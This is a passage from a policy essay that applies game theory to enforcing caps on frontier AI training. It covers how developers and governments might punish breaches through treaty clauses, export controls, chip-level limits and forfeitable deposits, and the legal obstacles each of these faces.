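| Gain as large as the loss | 3 | 3 | 0% | Yes |
| Large gain, smaller response that halves both | 1 | 1.5 | 33% | Yes |
| Large gain, response with most of the profit removed | 0.5 | 1.5 | 67% | No |
| Large gain, greater fear of a race | 2 | 6 | 67% | No |

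An agreement could remove much of the profit from responding to a breach by letting the responding developers train a stronger model but not sell it until the panel had confirmed the breach. Until then, they would keep up with the violator at their own expense. The restriction would also make their threat to respond less credible, because they would gain less by carrying it out. The gain needs to be large enough that developers respond to real breaches but too small to make them invent false ones.

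Fear of catastrophe has the opposite effect, because it raises *v*. Developers that expect a race to end badly for themselves will want strong evidence before they start one. Altman and Amodei both describe the danger this way, and a developer that believed them would hesitate. But a developer that thinks the risk is small has a low threshold, and if it can end the agreement alone, the others' caution does not help. If the fear is great enough, it also stops developers from responding to a real breach, as in Gan's game when a contested race carries an 80% risk.

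Finally, governments could direct the response, so that a company could report a suspected breach but not act on it. This would reduce the pretext problem, because a government does not receive the company's profits. Some of the problem would remain, since a government has its own interest in a national lead and would probably depend on the companies for much of its evidence. With Gan's payoffs, a country should restart training only if it is at least 79% sure of a breach. If national revenue or military value added 0.5 to the payoff from restarting, this threshold would fall to 53%.

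### Capability that members cannot hand back

Suppose the punishment is justified and works, so the violator admits the breach and wants to return to the cap. By then, both the violator and the developers that responded have models above the limit. Oil producers in this position would cut their output, but a developer has nothing comparable to cut, because it keeps what it learned from training even after it stops.

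The members could agree to delete the new models, but nobody could easily confirm that they had. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Running one copy would take a few dozen H100 chips, while satellites can reliably detect a data centre only when it has about 10,000. Cheating is also easier after the breach, because a developer has to hide only a file instead of a long training run. The reward for hiding it is larger too, because everyone else has deleted their models.

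After a model was deleted, its engineers would still remember which ideas worked and could repeat the training run for less money. The developer might also have used the model to write code, generate training data or design its successor before deleting it. By contrast, naval powers could watch one another break up a battleship, and even experienced shipbuilders could not launch another in a few weeks.

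The more likely result is a higher cap, like the battleship limit of 1938. This rewards the violator, which may have wanted a higher cap from the start, and gives any developer that finds the new cap too tight a reason to violate it too. Each round leaves the members with more capable models and, if safety research has not kept pace, closer to the danger the cap was meant to hold off.

The harm from a false alarm is permanent for the same reason. That makes *v* larger and should make developers more careful while the agreement works. After the first breach the effect reverses, because members that no longer expect to recover the original limit have less to lose from a second round of training.

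Anthropic's waiting period suggests a partial remedy. Members could keep the models they trained during a punishment but agree not to use them for AI research. They would keep the gain, but it would not help them build the next model. The embedded evaluators would have to check how each laboratory used its models, and a 14-day rule would be far too short. A developer would also find it hard to separate research from ordinary programming, since Anthropic said, according to The Next Web, that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

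### Who pays for enforcement

Developers need little encouragement to punish a rival by training beyond the cap themselves. Other responses cost money and bring the company that carries them out no special benefit. The company has to investigate, publish the accusation, risk a lawsuit, or refuse to do business with the violator. If the response restores the cap, every member benefits, including those that did nothing.

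Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's for data-centre capacity, according to Berkowitz. If Anthropic exceeded a cap, Musk's company could hurt it quickly by cutting off this capacity, but the company would lose the revenue, while OpenAI and Google would share the benefit at no cost. Nvidia, which also signed the White House accord, could refuse to sell chips to a violator, but it too would lose sales to protect an agreement among its customers.

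The companies face what game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that one company acting alone can stop a violator, that stopping it adds 2 to the payoff of each of the other companies, and that acting subtracts 1 from the payoff of any company that does so. Each would act if it were sure that nobody else would. If they cannot coordinate and all use the same strategy, in equilibrium each acts only some of the time.

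| Companies able to act | Chance that a given company acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 21% | 40% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

Enforcement is less likely when more members could carry it out. The members could avoid this by naming one of themselves as the enforcer in advance or by paying an outside body from a common fund. Froyn and Hovi's climate proposal also fixed the number of punishers, but countries wanted that role because they gained from it. No AI developer would want the role, so the members would have to share the cost before they knew who the violator was.

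The agreement can therefore lead to too much of one kind of punishment and too little of another. Developers will be quick to punish defection by training beyond the cap, which damages it, and slow to use measures that would preserve the cap but burden them more.

### Competition law

Developers need a lawful agreement before they can punish a breach of it. American and European competition law both treat agreements between competitors to limit output as among the most serious offences, and a joint promise to train less could look like one. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and wants the US government to permit them. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that in Europe there is "nobody to ask" for such permission. Since 2004, companies there have generally had to judge for themselves whether an agreement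 between them qualifies for an exemption.

Without an exemption, an agreement between competing developers to cap training carries legal risk. Jointly refusing to supply a violator would help preserve the cap, but the developers might face a claim that they had organised a boycott. A developer that responds to a rival by building a better model is legally safe, because the law encourages competition, but this response destroys the cap.

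Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, opposes an exemption because, he argues, a few powerful companies from one country would set the limits for everyone. This concern applies especially to punishment, because established developers could use their control of chips, cloud services or safety standards against a newcomer that had never agreed to the cap. Requiring a public authority to approve both the limit and each penalty would address much of this objection.

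Each developer can admit evaluators or delay a model without permission. Huamani and Chan report that Altman told followers OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that Altman also suggested, on the day of Amodei's first essay, that a coordinated plan might come soon. The accord that followed 17 days later covers controls and audits, which raise fewer legal problems than a shared limit on training.

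### When governments sign and companies train

A treaty between the United States and China would bind governments, which do little frontier training themselves. American companies are eager to make progress, which makes a US threat to restart training credible, but the government would have much less control over how far they went. If it had promised a proportionate response, it would have to keep restraining its companies just when it had the strongest reason to let them train freely.

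If punishing defection by over-provision required more training than the companies found profitable, the US government would have to pay for it or order it. The companies might refuse because they thought the run unsafe, or they might take the money and build what they had planned anyway. A rival government therefore could not be sure that a US threat would lead to the promised training.

A company may also breach the agreement secretly, without its government's knowledge. The other state then has to decide whether the breach is a national project or the work of a rogue developer, a distinction missing from Gan's model. A treaty could hold each government responsible for every developer on its territory. Governments would then have reason to watch their companies closely, and companies would have reason to report a domestic rival whose cheating might free foreign competitors from the cap.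 But a company that wanted to resume training itself might also accuse a domestic rival in order to trigger a restart.

Governments can control companies in ways that competitors cannot. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that governments could hold developers accountable for the risks of their products and limit data centres' access to electricity and water. A government could apply these measures to one violator while the other developers stayed under the cap. But Wachter considered the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" in the present state of the world.

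## Clauses, trade measures and hardware that could bind the response

A government that has threatened to punish a defector can change its mind after the defection, and so can its successor. If the remaining members of a training cap are to over-provide training or enforcement, something must bind them to a response they would by then rather skip. They could try to write the response into the treaty, trade rules or the chips themselves, or back it with a forfeitable deposit.

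### What treaty law permits after a breach

The general rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China has joined the convention, and the United States accepts much of it as customary law without having joined. Article 60 covers material breach, meaning either a repudiation that the convention does not allow or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Training above an agreed cap would almost certainly be a material breach.

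A material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to end or suspend it. If the treaty has more members, the others can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement, either towards the violator alone or for everyone. A member that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any member can also suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes the position of every party. Lawyers usually cite disarmament treaties as the example of this last case, and a training cap resembles them. A single member could therefore respond to such a breach by lawfully restarting frontier training without the consent of the rest.

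All of these are rights to do less under the treaty, and no member has to use them. Article 60 would allow the self-interested restart in Gan's model, but it contains nothing like the schedule in Masoudi's farsighted rule. Members that want such a duty have to write it into the treaty, which they can do because the treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60.

The rules on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission set out in 2001 provide a separate legal basis for extra enforcement. Under these rules, an injured state may take countermeasures, such as withholding trade benefits it would otherwise owe. It may not use force, must stop when the violator complies, and must keep the measures in proportion to the injury. The proportionality requirement can weaken deterrence, because a state that expects to escape detection most of the time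 will be deterred only by a penalty larger than its gain, and a penalty that large may be out of proportion to the injury.

A notice period could also delay the response. A state that wants to suspend a treaty must normally notify the others and wait three months, as under the escalator clause of the 1936 naval treaty. But the convention makes an exception for special urgency, and a government that had just discovered a secret training run would surely invoke it.

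### Notice periods and later governments

Finke surveyed the exit terms of nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties. The terms mostly set out how a single state may leave, and none sets a condition that would end the whole treaty if met.

| Treaty | Notice required | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, ending the treaty for all | Japan |
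| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea, in 1993 (reversed) and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | United States, leaving in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody |
| New START, 2010 | Three months | Nobody, though Russia suspended its participation |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year, after an initial three | United States, twice |
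| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Twelve months | Nobody |

Finke gives the notice period for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X of the treaty says three. Governments can interpret even these notice periods loosely. In 2003 North Korea claimed that it needed to give only one day's notice, because it had halted its first withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. Many other members still do not recognise that it has left.

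Finke bases the recommended four months' notice on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, has bought enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build the data centre. Construction could take as little as four months. (The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months.) Four months' notice would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier comparison by Koremenos and Nau, but it could still be too long if builders get faster.

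Finke includes a withdrawal clause only because a non-member might develop frontier AI. Without such a clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would generally prevent a state from leaving, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied it. Article 62 adds a narrow exception for a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke thinks a non-member nearing the frontier might qualify.

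The notice period also limits how long a treaty can bind the members that are supposed to punish. Suppose the treaty requires them to enforce the cap against a defector for a year at their own expense. A member that dislikes this duty can give notice on the first day and be free of it after four months, so the remaining eight months are voluntary.

A change of government makes such an exit more likely. American presidents have ended treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Congress can try to prevent this, as it did with a December 2023 law that forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar law could protect a training cap, although a later Congress could repeal it. The law would keep the United States in the treaty but would not require it to punish defectors.

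Finke expects concern for their reputations to keep great powers compliant. But a good reputation is worth most if states with advanced AI keep gaining from trade with states that lack it, and Finke is not sure they will. Reputation also gives states more reason to comply with the cap than to punish violations, because a state does not break its word by declining to use a right to retaliate. Other states could accuse a member of failing to respond only if the treaty required a specific response by a specific date. Even then, if all the remaining members agreed to skip the response, hardly anyone would be left to object.

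### What draft AI treaties require after a breach

The drafts so far leave the response to the members' discretion. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the most detailed procedure. A member that suspects another must notify the suspect, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. A council can then order an inspection by majority vote, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. The whole process could take about a week, well within the 12-month response window that Gan's main example starts with.

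The later steps are optional. If the council finds a violation, it "can" impose or recommend penalties, and members "may" resort to sabotage or air strikes, normally after trying trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The other members promise not to retaliate against a member that uses sabotage or air strikes.

The first article comes closest to imposing a duty. It requires each member to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against dangerous development in states outside the treaty, so a member can comply by not interfering. Only members may own or operate large AI clusters or make the chips for them, so a state that withdraws loses its legal access to supplies from the others without any further vote. This is a form of club reciprocity. But a state that secretly breaches the cap keeps its membership and access until the council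 acts.

The council's design determines who can block a penalty. In this draft it has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council, and no member has a veto. Ten members make a quorum, so six could prevent a decision by staying away. In the later version by Scher and colleagues, the council begins with only the United States and China. If its decisions need both votes, the accused country can block any penalty. The *Summary* of that version from MIRI, where Scher works, describes sanctions and asset restrictions as steps that states "might take".

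Scholefield and colleagues would give a network of national AI safety institutes authority to pause development that poses unacceptable risks. This would stop a dangerous project but would not penalize a state for breaking its promise. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants governments to agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in AI research done by AI, that would require specified steps in development to slow or pause. These triggers would lead to more restraint from everyone. Wagman separately asks that cheating carry consequences serious enough to make compliance rational.

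There are good reasons for the discretion. Few governments would sign a treaty that committed them to bombing a data centre on a majority vote, and an automatic strike after a false alarm would be a disaster. Milder penalties could be made more binding than the word "may" makes them. The table compares three ways to do this.

| | Restricting trade in AI inputs | Limits built into chips | A deposit forfeited on breach |
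|---|---|---|---|
| Is it extra enforcement aimed at the defector? | Yes, but suppliers lose sales too | Yes, if only the defector's chips stop | Yes |
| Does it act automatically? | Only if the law makes restriction the default | Yes, if chips need regular permission to run | Only if an outside holder can act alone |
| Who could block it? | Exporting governments, under pressure from their firms | Those who issue permission, or a defector that removes the limits | The holder, or members that agree to waive it |
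| Does it work against a country that makes its own chips? | Less as its industry improves | Only if inspectors watch its factories | Yes, if the deposit is out of its reach |

### Restricting trade in AI inputs

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. They want the threat to bring China into an agreement, but the same measures could punish a later defection. Exporting countries would cut off the advanced chips, chipmaking machines or computing services that a defector needs.

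The main objection to trade measures is that they also hurt the responder. When the United States widened its export controls in autumn 2025, Beijing answered ten days later with licensing requirements for rare-earth metals and magnets, according to War on the Rocks. The two sides then suspended their measures for a year. According to The Wire China (2025), the Chinese restrictions forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its controls. War on the Rocks judges that the American hold over semiconductors would have outlasted the Chinese hold over rare earths if both governments had pushed to the limit, but neither did. A defector cares less about who would win a full trade war than about how soon the responder would want to stop.

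American policy has been stricter since then, but far from automatic. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that a rule of November 2026 restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes an administration divided over how to regulate these sales. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes a choice between using the controls in bargaining and enforcing them firmly, and expects something in between. A rival that has seen Washington bargain over chips can hope to avoid punishment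 by offering a concession on something else.

A treaty could make the restrictions apply by default unless somebody stops them. The Security Council did this in 2015 when it lifted its sanctions on Iran under the nuclear deal. If a party to the deal reported serious non-compliance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over Russian and Chinese objections. Russia and China could not block the decision, but they then declared it void and could still ignore it.

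Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar default for AI in 2023. An international body would certify countries whose oversight met its standards, and members would pass laws banning imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. Losing a certificate would automatically trigger the ban, and a government that wanted to spare the defector would have to change its law.

An embargo does little if the defector already has the chips it needs. On Gan's assumptions about the growth of computing power, a project cut off from new chips on the first day would take about 17 months to do research that would otherwise take 12, ignoring anything it learns from others. Even a perfect embargo would therefore gain the responders only about five months, and less if they discovered the breach late.

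Embargoes leak in practice. Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, that is equivalent to roughly 1.5 million H100s, about the size of the hidden project that readers of Plan A worried about. Rhodium Group calls the controls' results patchy, partly because Washington was slow to close loopholes. China had time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory, and foreign suppliers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep servicing machines at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker.

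Controls also encourage a country to make its own chips. The historian Chris Miller, cited in Just Security, estimates that China has invested the equivalent of the whole American CHIPS Act, about $52.7 billion, almost every year since 2014. The threat of controls is strongest before the rival's industry matures. If the United States imposes them early to get a deal, it may have little leverage left to enforce one.

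### Limits built into chips

A limit built into the hardware would work without a trade ministry. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes AI chips that carry a second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure, which can produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. Under one kind of agreement, members would use the processor only to verify how each other's clusters were being used. Under another, the chips would also carry rules and would not run any job that broke them.

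Either verification alone or rules built into the chips could give a defector the larger head start, depending on how long the defector takes to start a forbidden training run and how long the other members take to respond. Under verification alone, the defector can start at once on chips it already has, but the other members' chips are also unrestricted, so they can resume training above the cap as soon as they learn of the breach. With built-in rules, the defector must first defeat the mechanism on thousands of chips or secretly make chips without it. This is difficult, and inspectors may notice the preparations. If the defector succeeds, though, the other members' chips will still be unable to train above the cap.

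Suppose a defector needs *p* months to escape the rules built into its chips, unlocking everyone else's chips takes *u* months, and monitors are as likely to notice the defector's preparations as its training. The responders then have *p* − *u* months more than they would under verification alone, so the built-in rules help them if *p* is larger than *u*.

With Gan's figures, the unlocking time *u* has to be short. The most monitoring that the two countries would pay for takes 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance of a finding. The window is 12 months when the pause begins, so if a defector already had free chips, deterrence would fail if unlocking took more than 5.1 months. A year into the pause, the window is 8.6 months, which leaves 1.7 months for unlocking. Members could agree on an emergency code that released the chips within hours, but a member that wanted to end the cap would then only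 need to convince whoever held the code that there had been a breach.

The hardware could instead punish the defector directly. Finke mentions, but does not rely on, proposals under which members hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt another member's AI development by withholding a key. If chips stopped whenever a key expired, the punishment would require no action. It would also leave the cap in place, unlike a restart. The defector could withhold its own keys in return, so the responder should expect to lose the use of its chips too. If the mechanism could not distinguish training runs from other uses, such as a hospital's booking system, both countries would lose those services as well as frontier research.

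The main objection to chips that a rival could stop is that governments would fear a back door. Aarne and Petrie, who wrote the report on hardware guarantees, consider several ways to reassure them. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Using two processors might double the cost of security from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Alternatively, each bloc could build the sealed enclosure around the other's chips, since it has a strong incentive to make that enclosure hard to open. Aarne and Petrie doubt that the blocs could also build each other's processors, because a hidden flaw in the licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

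A country that makes its own chips would have to admit inspectors to its factories. One proposed check is to test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. At that rate, the chance of catching at least one of *n* compromised devices is 1 − 0.999*ⁿ*.

| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

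Sampling would almost certainly expose an attempt to get enough compromised chips for a large training cluster through the official production line, provided the tests could recognise a compromised chip. It would not prevent the theft of a finished model, which may require only one compromised device, and it would miss chips from a factory that the inspectors do not know about. The millions of AI chips already in use have no such mechanism, so members would have to register and monitor them for as long as they remained useful.

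### Deposits forfeited on breach

Members could also pay deposits in advance, as the economists Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt proposed in 2009. If every party pays, each gets its deposit back once it has done its share. If any party refuses to pay, those that paid get a refund and the agreement does not start.

In the four-party example, a party that withholds its unit of restraint gains 0.7, so a deposit of 0.8 is enough to deter it. A free-rider would get 0.9 minus 0.8, or 0.1, instead of the 0.2 it gets by complying. The holder needs no power over the parties, since it already has the money. But a fifth party brings back the problem of a threat that the others would prefer to drop. If it refuses to pay, the rules cancel the agreement and everyone gets 0. The other four would rather go ahead without it and get 0.2 each, which would leave the fifth with 1.2.

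A field experiment published in 2010 tested whether people could bind themselves with a deposit they would forfeit if they failed. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered a random selection of smokers in the Philippines a six-month savings account. Those who passed a urine test for nicotine at the end got their money back, and those who failed forfeited it to charity. Only 11% accepted the offer. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at 12 months. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, it raised their success rate by about 27 percentage points.

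The smokers were more like the remaining members than the defector, because they wanted to stop themselves from giving in later. Few people made deposits, but the deposits worked for those who did. However, a bank could enforce the contract under Philippine law, and no smoker could bargain with the laboratory about the result. States would have to create for themselves both a way to enforce the agreement and a finding that members couldn't negotiate.

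The sums would also be of a different order of magnitude. Suppose each country in Gan's game makes a deposit, which it forfeits if it secretly breaches the agreement and its rival discovers this in time. The table gives the smallest deposit that deters a breach, first for the case where discovery leads to a contested race, then for the case where the countries forgive the breach and resume the pause.

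| Chance of timely discovery | Deposit needed if a race follows | Deposit needed if the pause resumes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 1.63 |
| 50% | None | 0.7 |

The last column shows why a deposit is attractive. A deposit can deter a breach even when everyone expects the pause to resume, which no threat to restart can do, and the responder loses nothing when the violator forfeits its money. This assumes that the violator gains nothing lasting from what it trained before discovery. But survival is worth 1 on Gan's scale, so even 0.7 is far more than any treasury could deposit. Money could close only a small gap in deterrence, such as the 0.13 needed when monitors have a 30% chance of success. Deposits might work better among companies, whose gain from exceeding a cap is largely commercial.

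A deposit works against a country that makes its own chips, but only if the country can't get the money back on its own. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, which showed that even a large state can lose access to its foreign assets and presumably made other states warier of leaving assets abroad. If the other members held the deposit and kept whatever a violator forfeited, they would have a motive to invent breaches. An independent holder avoids this problem, provided that it is willing to enforce a forfeiture.

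The European Union's experience suggests that making penalties nearly automatic may not ensure that they are imposed. Rules adopted in 2011 allowed the EU to demand deposits of 0.2% of national income from euro countries that broke its budget limits, and to impose fines of the same size. A penalty recommended by the European Commission would stand unless a qualified majority of governments voted it down within ten days. In 2016 the governments found that Spain and Portugal had failed to act on their deficits. The Commission then recommended cancelling the fines, and the governments agreed. The voting rule made it hard for governments to block a penalty, but the Commission, which had to propose it, did not want one either.

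Members could also put down deposits that they would forfeit if they failed to punish an exit. In Masoudi's seven-country treaty, each of the six remaining members loses 0.176 by following the farsighted rule after an exit. If each stood to forfeit 0.2 for not following it, they would lose less by punishing. But if the forfeited money went to a third party, that party would get nothing when the six punished, so it would accept a small payment to release them. The release would save the six 1.054 in total and the leaver 0.904, so the leaver would gladly contribute to the payment. To prevent such a deal, the holder would have to destroy forfeited deposits automatically, but then the six would also have to punish after a false alarm or lose their deposits.
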